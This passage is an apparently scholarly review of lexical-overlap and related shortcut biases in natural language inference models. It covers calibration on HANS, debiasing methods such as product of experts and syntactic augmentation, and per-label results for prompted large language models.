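Confidence shows whether a classifier chose entailment narrowly or by a wide margin, which predicted labels do not. Rajaee and colleagues compared BERT's confidence for entailment and non-entailment on a random sample of SNLI pairs at four levels of overlap. With full overlap, confidence was far higher for entailment. With low or no overlap, it was clearly higher for non-entailment, so the reverse overlap bias appears in the probabilities as well as in the labels.

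Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured something closely related for BERT-base trained on SNLI. Their score for a pair is

log₂ p(true label, given the pair) − log₂ p(true label, given no input)

The second probability comes from a separate model trained on empty inputs, which can learn only how common each label is. In SNLI, each label has a probability of about 1/3. A score of 0 means reading the pair did not help, and a negative score means it made the true label look less likely.

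They also retrained BERT on altered inputs, such as shuffled words or only the words the two sentences share. The next table shows their average scores converted to geometric mean probabilities for the true label, taking 1/3 as the starting point.

| What BERT receives | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
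| Hypothesis only | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Shared words only | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Shared words help most with entailment, which is consistent with the overlap shortcut. But they help less than the hypothesis alone does, and some of their value may come from which words are shared rather than how many. Shuffling the words lowers the typical probability for entailment by only 0.03. BERT can therefore be nearly as confident on SNLI without word order, even though it needs word order to classify many of the non-entailment pairs in HANS.

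When Ethayarajh and colleagues grouped pairs by the number of shared words, entailments with no shared words had the lowest average score and contradictions with none had the highest. Rajaee and colleagues' BERT model was slightly more accurate on entailments with no shared words than on those with very low overlap. Both results can be right, because the models had different training data and a logarithmic score penalises confident errors heavily. Giving the true label a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.4 lowers the score by more than five points, but either prediction may count as one error when measuring accuracy.

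### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of predictions in band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Two experiments show how much calibration on NLI depends on the test set. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained models on SNLI and tested them on SNLI and MNLI. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained T5-base, which produces its answers as text, on MNLI and tested it on MNLI, HANS and the adversarial dataset ANLI. The two groups defined their confidence bands differently, so small differences between their ECE values mean little.

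| Model | Training data | Test data | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | SNLI | 88.3% | 1.3 |
| ESIM | SNLI | MNLI | 60.9% | 12.8 |
| BERT | SNLI | SNLI | 90.0% | 2.5 |
| BERT | SNLI | MNLI | 73.5% | 7.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | SNLI | 91.2% | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | MNLI | 78.8% | 3.6 |
| T5 | MNLI | MNLI | 86.5% | 8.4 |
| T5 | MNLI | HANS | 55.1% | 37.3 |
| T5 | MNLI | ANLI | 31.3% | 54.3 |

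The pre-trained models did only moderately worse when moved between SNLI and MNLI. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) found in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* that calibration also worsened in the opposite direction, from MNLI to SNLI, for all five models they tested. But this move hardly tests the overlap shortcut, because pairs with full overlap are usually entailment in both datasets. On HANS only half of such pairs are entailment, and T5's average confidence there was 92.4%.

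T5's confidence was also a poor guide to which of its HANS answers were wrong. It averaged 94.0% on correct predictions and 90.3% on errors, a difference of less than 4 points, compared with more than 12 on MNLI. A fact-checking system that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss many of these errors. McCoy and colleagues observed that their models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability, but this is weaker evidence of overconfidence because it includes probabilities as low as 0.51.

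The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before the softmax. Dividing scores of 2, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. For BERT trained on SNLI, Desai and Durrett found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE on MNLI from 7.0 to 3.6. Xiao and colleagues found it the most effective of four corrections. But for T5 on HANS, it left an ECE of 28.9. Confidence fell to 85.6% on correct predictions and 82.0% on errors, and the difference between them stayed the same. Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest probability, so it cannot change per-class accuracy.

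Chen and colleagues had more success with a second training task, in which a model learns to predict whether an answer is right. This sharply reduced the model's confidence in wrong answers, including on test data unlike the training data.

### Why calibration needs checking within overlap bins

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a badly calibrated group of pairs. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 are right. Its ECE is zero. But if 50 of the pairs have full lexical overlap and it is right on only 30 of them, its accuracy in that group is 60%, so it is overconfident there by 30 percentage points.

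Even a separate check at full overlap can miss the shortcut if the test data resembles the training data. About 96% of full-overlap pairs in SNLI are entailments. A classifier that labeled every such pair an entailment with 0.96 confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on that group without using word order. On HANS, the same classifier would be overconfident by 46 points. So the large confidence gap that Rajaee and colleagues found at full overlap is not in itself a calibration error.

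The check therefore needs a test set in which both labels are common at each level of overlap. HANS provides this at full overlap, so Chen and colleagues' result in effect covers one overlap bin. Neither Desai and Durrett nor Xiao and colleagues divided their calibration results by overlap, and there is no widely used equivalent of HANS for low overlap.

### Confidence during training

Longer training tends to make wrong predictions more confident. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy eventually levels off while confidence keeps rising, and that confidence in errors rises throughout. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a similar effect over ten passes through SNLI. By the end, the models' average score was at its lowest, although test accuracy had declined only slightly. If the probability of the true label falls from 0.2 to 0.02, accuracy does not change, because the prediction was already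 wrong.

Chen and colleagues also found that larger models were more confident in their errors, while Xiao and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on unfamiliar data. Both can be true, because expected calibration error (ECE) falls when accuracy rises faster than average confidence, even if the model becomes more confident in its remaining errors.

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that RoBERTa-large gave to each training pair's true label after every pass through the data. They call the average of these probabilities the pair's "confidence" and their standard deviation its "variability". Confidence here refers to the true label, even when the model predicts a different one.

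| Probability of true label after three passes (invented) | Average | Variability | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Hard to learn |

Most SNLI pairs are easy to learn, but a model with an overlap shortcut should find full-overlap non-entailments hard and full-overlap entailments easy. A pair can also be hard to learn because its label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector of label errors on the model's average confidence in each pair's label, and it flagged about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs. In a small manual check, 76% of the flagged pairs were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. Low average confidence on a full-overlap non-entailment pair is therefore a reason to recheck the label before attributing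 the difficulty to the shortcut.

### When confidence can reveal a shortcut

A confident correct answer on an overlapping pair is not evidence of a shortcut. Given "The judge was paid by the actor", a classifier should be confident that the actor paid the judge, whether it parsed the passive or only matched the words. Confident errors are more informative, but T5 averaged 84% confidence on its errors on MNLI and 86% on ANLI, so such errors are not specific to overlap. They point to the overlap shortcut when they are concentrated on non-entailment pairs with full overlap, where the shortcut would cause them, and are rare on similar entailment pairs.

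Edits to a pair provide a more direct test, because the two explanations predict opposite changes in the entailment probability.

| Edit to the pair | Correct label | If the classifier worked out the meaning | If it relied on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "judge" and "actor" in the premise | Becomes non-entailment | Probability falls | No change |
| Replace "paid" with "compensated" in the hypothesis | Stays entailment | Little change | Probability falls |

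Naik and colleagues reported only accuracy for their label-preserving edits, and accuracy changes only when an edit flips the predicted label. Entailment probabilities would also show smaller effects, such as a drop from 0.99 to 0.70 when an edit removes one shared word.

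## What in training creates the bias, and what reduces it?

Fine-tuning on NLI data creates the overlap bias, and a few dozen examples are enough. Larger models, more pre-training text and extra training pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut all weaken it. But several methods designed to remove the bias seem mainly to make a model predict entailment less often at full overlap, without making it better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment. Nearly all of this evidence concerns overlap. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT not to rely on length, they found little length bias to correct.

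### From a few examples to a strong bias

Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT for the bias before any NLI training. In their fill-in-the-blank version of the task, where "yes" stands for entailment, BERT was about equally accurate on both halves of HANS. They then fine-tuned it on small samples of MNLI and, for comparison, on samples in which each label was equally common at each of four levels of overlap: full, 0.5 to just below 1, below 0.5, and zero.

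| Sample size (K) | MNLI, ordinary sample | HANS entailment / non-entailment, ordinary sample | HANS entailment / non-entailment, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5 / 53.1% | – |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2 / 34.4% | 95.6 / 9.3% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3 / 3.3% | 82.2 / 21.5% |
| 64 | 49.6% | 99.4 / 1.1% | 69.8 / 35.1% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9 / 0.1% | 95.7 / 7.7% |
| 256 | 56.4% | 98.1 / 3.3% | 84.9 / 17.5% |
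| 512 | 61.4% | 100 / 0.1% | 86.8 / 15.8% |

With ordinary samples, BERT predicted entailment for nearly every HANS example from K = 32 onwards. Its accuracy on MNLI rose at every step, so it was not predicting entailment for every input.

The even scores at K = 0 are weaker evidence than they look, because BERT could hardly do the task at all and so had little chance to show a bias. The scores imply a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.3, and 42% on MNLI is not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The result does rule out that pre-training alone makes BERT answer "yes" whenever words repeat, but pre-training could still make repeated words an easy feature to pick up later.

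The speed of the change suggests that BERT learns the rule from ordinary pairs rather than from pairs with full overlap. Only about 1.6% of MNLI's entailments have full overlap, so 32 drawn at random would include one only about 40% of the time. BERT probably learned that more shared words make entailment more likely, then applied this to HANS, where every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

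Balancing the samples helped, but inconsistently. At K = 256, accuracy on non-entailment averaged 17.5% with a standard deviation of 21.5 points over three runs. Accuracy was most even across the labels at K = 64, but d′ was only about 0.1, so BERT was less biased but could still barely tell the labels apart. The overlap categories were also so broad that entailments between 0.5 and 1, for instance, could still have had higher overlap than the other pairs in that range, which would have left BERT some of the original cue.

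### The same training can produce different models

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* describes 100 BERT models fine-tuned on the same MNLI data. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On MNLI, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. On some HANS constructions, their results varied widely.

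| Non-entailment construction | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive with roles reversed | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Clause outside "if" or "unless" | 0% | 0% | 3% |

MNLI evidently does not determine whether a model should use word order to reject a hypothesis that swaps words in the premise. Many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and small random differences between training runs decide which one a model reaches. For passives and conditionals, however, no run found a good solution, so this randomness cannot be the only problem.

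This variation makes small improvements hard to interpret. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap group had a standard deviation of 12 points, so an average over three runs has a standard error of about 7 points (12/√3). The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 10 points, so a new method could appear to gain 10 points on these pairs by chance.

### Larger models and longer training

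Pre-training does not create the bias, and more pre-training seems to help a model overcome it. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on MNLI for up to 20 passes through the data. On HANS, a BERT with no pre-training scored 49.9%, BERT-base 62.5%, BERT-large 71.4%, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base share an architecture and differ mainly in the amount of pre-training text, which probably explains much of the nearly 12-point gap between them.

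Longer fine-tuning also reduced the bias. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Within MNLI, non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap took longer to learn than the rest. The usual practice of stopping when the MNLI score levels off would therefore end training too early for these pairs.

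The benefit of extra training passes is less certain. Tu and colleagues compare their 62.5% with the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues obtained, but Rajaee and colleagues' BERT scored 63.9% after only three passes. Training for 20 passes instead of three raised their BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailment examples by only 3.3 points and did not improve their RoBERTa's.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports much larger effects on the lexical overlap group of HANS. It measures reliance on overlap as accuracy on entailment minus accuracy on non-entailment, so a smaller difference counts as an improvement. The next table gives the paper's median accuracies over six runs, with the d′ and criterion (c) they imply. A negative c means a bias towards entailment.

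| Model | Passes | Entailment | Non-entailment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 1.2 | −1.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 3.8 | −1.0 |
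| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.1 | −0.6 |

BERT-base's bias toward entailment fell from 93.7 points to 18.5 by the subtraction measure, but the model had not learned to recognise entailment. It still accepted 56.5% of the non-entailments, hardly fewer than the 62.0% of true entailments it accepted. RoBERTa-base did improve at the task, rejecting far more non-entailments while still accepting nearly all the true entailments.

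BERT-base's drop to 62.0% on entailment is unusual. All 100 models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* scored at least 93% on the same group after three passes through the training data. Bandel and colleagues varied the learning rate between runs, which may have contributed to the drop. The medians for the two labels may also come from different runs.

They suspect that larger models are better at learning from rare cases in general. To test this, they compared how well larger and smaller models predicted the words in 3,000 sentences that the models had not seen. Perplexity, a measure on which lower is better, was 4% lower for BERT-large than for BERT-base on ordinary sentences and 15% lower on improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the reductions were 8% and 33%. The pattern fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that predicting improbable sentences better causes a model to stop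 using the overlap rule.

### Adding pairs that break the rule

The most direct remedy is to add the kinds of training examples that MNLI lacks. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates, none of which appeared in the test set, and added them to MNLI's training set, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every group in HANS, and their MNLI scores rose by 0.3 points. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, reached only 26% on the non-entailment pairs in the lexical overlap group and lost 6.4 points on MNLI.

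A perfect score might only mean that BERT had memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time withholding six of the 30 templates from training and testing on those six.

| Withheld example | Correct label | BERT trained on MNLI alone | BERT with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
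| The doctor that thanked the judge called the banker → The judge called the banker | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | Non-entailment | 49% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
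| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

Some of the transfer is impressive, since BERT rejected every swapped sentence without having seen that template in training. The conditional sentences show why both labels matter. When McCoy and colleagues withheld both the "unless" and "because" templates, BERT rejected almost everything from both. It scored 100% on "unless" as a result, but it had lost its earlier, partial ability to tell the two apart.

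When the only passives in its training data were correct, BERT accepted passives with reversed roles, and when the only ones were reversed, it rejected correct passives. It seems to have learned one answer for all passives instead of working out who did what to whom.

BERT also improved on comparison sentences unlike any in HANS, but mostly on short ones. Its accuracy on non-entailment pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short pairs and from 26% to 33% for long ones, and it still accepted all the true entailments. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the short pairs gained more because most HANS sentences are short. The difference reflects a limit on what BERT learned from the added pairs and is not evidence that it treats short hypotheses as entailments.

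### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer added pairs to find out why BERT fails. BERT might not represent the necessary grammar, or it might represent the grammar but not learn to use it because doing so rarely helps on MNLI. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should help with others.

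Their best method takes an MNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and uses it as the new premise. A program swaps its subject and object to produce a new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labels the pair neutral. The new sentences can be odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and the labels are sometimes wrong, because if a seller met a buyer, the buyer usually also met the seller.

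With 1,215 such pairs, BERT's average accuracy on the non-entailments in the lexical overlap group rose from 28% to 73%, and its MNLI score stayed at about 84%. About 400 pairs, or 0.1% of MNLI, were enough for a perfect score on swapped sentences, but 101 pairs gave only 53%. BERT also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses, as in "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists". Accuracy on passives reached only 13%.

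Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents much of the relevant grammar but may lack what it needs for passives. However, part of the gain may have come from BERT becoming less likely to predict entailment for any pair with full overlap. Its accuracy on true entailments fell, and in the best model it was similar to the accuracy on non-entailments. If both were near 73%, d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two classes, would be about 1.2. BERT's usual scores of 96% and 28% on these pairs imply the same value.

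The less effective methods also fit this explanation. Turning the hypothesis into a passive adds words such as "by", so the pair no longer has full overlap and gives no direct evidence against the strict overlap rule. These passive pairs helped much less than the swapped ones, even on the passive sentences in HANS. Pairing the swapped hypothesis with its original premise also lowers the overlap, and it was less effective too. Comparing accuracy for each construction on both labels, before and after adding the swapped pairs, would help distinguish better use of grammar from a general tendency to predict entailment less often.

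Paraphrasing also weakens the link between overlap and entailment, because a reworded hypothesis is still entailed but shares fewer words with the premise. Liu and colleagues doubled their training data with automatically altered pairs and found that paraphrased hypotheses helped against the patterns that HANS tests. Swapping the premise and hypothesis helped mainly on other tests, including those of word meaning.

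### Training on forgotten examples

Adding swapped sentences requires someone to know which shortcut to target. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues avoid this by using a weak model to find the difficult pairs. Rajaee and colleagues applied this method to MNLI in three steps.

1. They trained a simple model that represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors and so cannot use word order.
2. They collected the training pairs that this model never classified correctly, or classified correctly once and later got wrong. There were about 66,000 of these "forgettable" pairs.
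3. They took a BERT model already trained on all of MNLI and fine-tuned it for a few more passes on those pairs alone.

The idea is that a model that ignores word order will fail on pairs whose surface features are misleading. The forgettable pairs do include a larger share of high-overlap non-entailments and low-overlap entailments than MNLI as a whole. BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailment rose from 29.3% to 55.9%, but its accuracy fell by 6.7 points on HANS entailment and 1.5 points on MNLI.

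### How product of experts works

Product of experts also uses a weak model, but throughout training. The weak model gives each label a probability p_w and the main model gives it a probability p_m. The method combines them as

y = softmax(log p_w + log p_m)

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to add up to 1. Training then adjusts the main model to make the combined probability of the true label as high as possible. At test time, the main model works alone.

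Suppose a training pair has full overlap and the weak model is confident that it is an entailment (the numbers are invented).

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.450 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Combined, after dividing by 0.476 | 0.945 | 0.038 | 0.017 |

Each training step pushes a label's score up or down in proportion to the gap between its probability and the target, which is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. If the pair is an entailment, ordinary training pushes the main model's entailment score up by 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. With the combined probabilities, the push is only 1 − 0.945 = 0.055, about a ninth as strong, so the main model learns little from a pair where the weak model already favors the correct label. If the pair is neutral, using the combined probabilities increases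 the downward push on the entailment score from 0.50 to 0.945.

A second calculation shows why this stops training from rewarding the shortcut. Suppose 90 of 100 full-overlap pairs are entailments, and the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3 regardless of overlap. The combined probability of entailment is then the weak model's 0.90. Each of the 90 entailments pushes the main model's entailment score up by 0.10, and each of the other 10 pairs pushes it down by 0.90. Both totals are 9, so on average training does not push the main model towards entailment at full overlap.

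The balance depends on the weak model being well calibrated. If it gave entailment a probability of 0.99 for the same pairs, the upward pushes would total 0.9 and the downward ones 9.9, and the main model would learn to lean towards non-entailment. The method also removes only a reward for following the shortcut, without adding new examples of how passives or conditionals work.

### What the methods gain and what they cost

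Rajaee and colleagues used a small version of BERT as the weak model. The table compares their product of experts to longer training and to training on forgettable examples. The d′ and c values come from their average accuracies on HANS.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 1.6 | −1.4 |
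| BERT, 20 passes | 83.4% | 99.0% | 32.6% | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 87.2% | 98.5% | 48.2% | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| RoBERTa, 20 passes | 86.9% | 97.8% | 48.2% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 85.6% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% | 1.4 | −0.1 |

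Product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailment, but lowered it by 26.9 points on entailment and 4.2 on MNLI. The lean towards entailment almost disappeared but d′ fell, so on these averages the gain came from a shift in the decision threshold rather than better discrimination. Training on forgettable examples was a better trade-off for BERT, because it removed about half of the lean and left d′ nearly unchanged.

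If the assumptions behind d′ hold, moving the threshold of the standard BERT model would have worked better than any of these methods. An ideal threshold would give the 79% calculated earlier, compared with 73.8% for forgettable examples and 66.9% for product of experts. The new threshold would have to apply only at full overlap, because shifting all predictions towards non-entailment would worsen the reverse overlap bias.

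Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a set of pairs that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers checked. This seems to contradict the view that the method merely moves the threshold. But Rajaee and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by label, so a shift towards non-entailment may account for some of the gain.

Other versions of the method have had better results. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a weak model given only a few surface features, BERT's overall HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8%. Accuracy on non-entailment reached 54.3% in the lexical overlap group, 15.3% for subsequences and 29.0% for constituents. These figures imply that accuracy on entailment fell only from about 99% to 95%, and that d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.2. MNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points.

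The choice of weak model may explain the disagreement. A small BERT learns much about NLI besides overlap, including sound inferences, and product of experts discourages the main model from relying on any of it. If the weak model is restricted to surface features, product of experts doesn't discourage the sound inferences. Liu and colleagues' overlap-only version fits this explanation, since it raised HANS accuracy by 7.2 points and lowered MNLI accuracy by only 0.7. Its final score of 71.0% on HANS requires a d′ of at least 1.1 under the same assumptions.

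Neither comparison is decisive, because d′ values calculated from average accuracies are rough. None of these studies reports hits and false alarms across all thresholds, which would show directly whether a treated model separates the labels better than an untreated one.

### The reverse bias survives

Methods aimed at full overlap do little at low overlap. Rajaee and colleagues tested longer training, forgettable examples and product of experts on SNLI pairs at seven levels of overlap. All three improved accuracy on non-entailment at full overlap, product of experts the most. At low overlap, the treated models still rejected many true entailments, much as the standard models did.

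This is surprising for the forgettable examples, because they contain a larger share of low-overlap entailments than MNLI does. When Rajaee and colleagues removed 1,801 of these pairs from the set, the results on HANS and WANLI hardly changed. Some low-overlap entailments may simply be hard. Labeling a long paraphrase as entailment requires information about which different words mean the same thing, and giving such pairs more weight doesn't add that information.

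Common test sets also make the problem easy to miss. *DBR* (2025) introduces a method that estimates how strongly each training example encourages a shortcut, and uses HANS and MNLI-hard to test NLI models on unfamiliar data. HANS has no low-overlap pairs, and MNLI-hard consists of pairs that a classifier gets wrong when given only the hypothesis. A method could therefore do well on both without reducing the reverse bias.

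### Do rare counterexamples explain robustness?

Tu and colleagues argue that pre-trained models do better on HANS because they learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. They removed more and more of MNLI's non-entailment pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily, and with 6.4% removed, most pre-trained models did no better than guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

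The kinds of HANS pairs on which models improve also support their account. Of the 727 full-overlap non-entailments they found in MNLI, 85% are of the lexical overlap type. BERT-base scored 75.8% on that group of HANS, counting both labels, but only 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences. RoBERTa-base's largest improvement over BERT was also in the lexical overlap group.

Rajaee and colleagues reached a different conclusion by removing pairs from the forgettable set. BERT's overall HANS accuracy was 73.8% with the full set, 71.7% without the set's 782 full-overlap non-entailments, and 72.3% without any of its 6,350 non-entailments that had at least 80% overlap. They infer that such pairs are not the main reason the method works.

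The two experiments are compatible because they removed pairs from different stages of training. Rajaee and colleagues' BERT had already seen every counterexample during its initial training on all of MNLI, so their result shows only that BERT does not need to see those pairs again in the second stage. Removing the pairs from the second stage still lowered BERT's accuracy on non-entailment by 5.6 points, and RoBERTa's by 8.9 points when the larger group was missing.

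Tu and colleagues' experiment has a different weakness. If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, they removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so most of the removed pairs must have been near-copies with a new word or two. In that case, the experiment shows that high-overlap non-entailments matter as a group, but not that the few hundred strict counterexamples are responsible.

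Their strongest evidence that small numbers of counterexamples matter comes from another task, deciding whether two questions are paraphrases. BERT, trained on several datasets at once, lost 7.7 points on a difficult test set when they removed 228 non-paraphrases with full overlap from the main training set, but only 1.6 points when they removed the same number of examples at random. A similar experiment for NLI would remove only the full-overlap counterexamples from every stage of training, and repeat the training many times.

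In NLI, adding SNLI and two paraphrase datasets to the training data also raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, but did not improve RoBERTa-base's. On the paraphrase task, removing the counterexamples from the main dataset eliminated most of the benefit, so the extra data seems to help models learn from those rare pairs rather than replace them.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

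Most methods target one shortcut at a time, and Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical account of how this can backfire. In a simplified model with two labels, each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct label. A cue that is right with probability ρ in training has the strength

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier's meaning cue is right 85% of the time (log-odds s = 1.73), its overlap cue 90% (2.20) and its negation cue 70% (0.85). The premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care" overlap almost fully, which wrongly suggests entailment, while the meaning and negation cues correctly suggest otherwise. The total is 1.73 − 2.20 + 0.85 = 0.38, which is positive, so the classifier is right. If training removes the negation cue but not the overlap cue, the total falls to −0.47 and the classifier is wrong.

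Removing the negation cue still helps when both cues mislead the classifier. When a hypothesis swaps two people and neither sentence contains a negation, the total rises from −1.32 to −0.47, so the classifier is still wrong but by a smaller margin. Alavi proves that, within this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups.

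Liu and colleagues' results look like an example. Standard BERT scored 63.8% on HANS. Training it against length lowered that score, and so did training it against overlap, length and hypothesis-only cues at once. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of all three weak models gave 61.5%, and multiplying the three sets of training weights gave 54.6%. Combining three separately reweighted models gave 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, but it requires running all three. Alavi's theory can explain only part of the length result, because length predicts MNLI labels so weakly that removing it should make little difference.

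Alavi also reports results for models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. Product of experts aimed at a known bias scored 69.8% overall and 58.5% on non-entailment, with 83.3% on MNLI. Those figures imply about 81% on HANS entailment and a d′ of 1.1, close to the value for Ravuru and Srivastava's version. Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's errors, scored lower, with 58.3% on HANS overall, 33.8% on non-entailment and 79.7% on MNLI. The first model's errors include mislabelled pairs as well as genuine counterexamples, so both receive extra weight.

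## Do large language models still show these biases?

Several of the large language models that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2024 were biased towards entailment at full lexical overlap. Others leaned towards non-entailment, and a small change to the prompt could reverse the lean. No published study seems to report current frontier models' accuracy on HANS, or on a similar test, separately for each label.

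### From fine-tuning to prompting

A prompted language model gets an instruction and the two sentences and answers in ordinary text. Researchers read the label from that text or compare the probabilities of the possible answer words. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, the model usually has no final layer that scores the labels and no dedicated NLI training. It may therefore never have learned MNLI's link between overlap and entailment, although its training data could have included NLI pairs.

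A model may also favour one answer whatever the sentences are. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of negation, reports results for several small open models on the same 42,000 prompts. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 followed the task reliably, but Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered "true" for nearly every input. On HANS, a model like the latter two would appear to follow the overlap rule, and only its answers to ordinary pairs would show otherwise.

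Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found a similar effect in larger models when they deleted every noun from MNLI pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most frequent label rose from 52% to 87% of its answers. To correct for this, they subtracted each label's average score over all pairs from its score on each pair, then picked the label with the highest result. For example (with invented numbers), if a model's average scores are 5 for entailment, 3 for neutral and 2 for contradiction, a pair that scores 5.2, 4.5 and 2.0 has corrected scores of 0.2, 1.5 and 0, so the answer changes from entailment to neutral. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance measured by raw accuracy and 49% measured by corrected accuracy.

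Subtracting a model's average entailment score from its scores could hide the overlap shortcut on HANS. Every HANS pair has full lexical overlap, so an overlap bias would raise that average, and subtracting it would remove the evidence of the bias. To avoid this, the average would have to come from ordinary pairs.

### Per-class results from 2024

Yuan and colleagues' test collection, Shortcut Suite, includes 3,000 pairs from each of the three HANS groups and a balanced set of 3,000 MNLI pairs. The table gives the results for prompts without examples.

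| Model | MNLI | Entailment: lexical / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailment: lexical / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.7 / 95.8 / 96.7% | 100.0 / 73.5 / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 81.3 / 88.6 / 77.9% | 97.7 / 48.6 / 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 69.5 / 58.6 / 67.5% | 83.8 / 58.3 / 40.2% |
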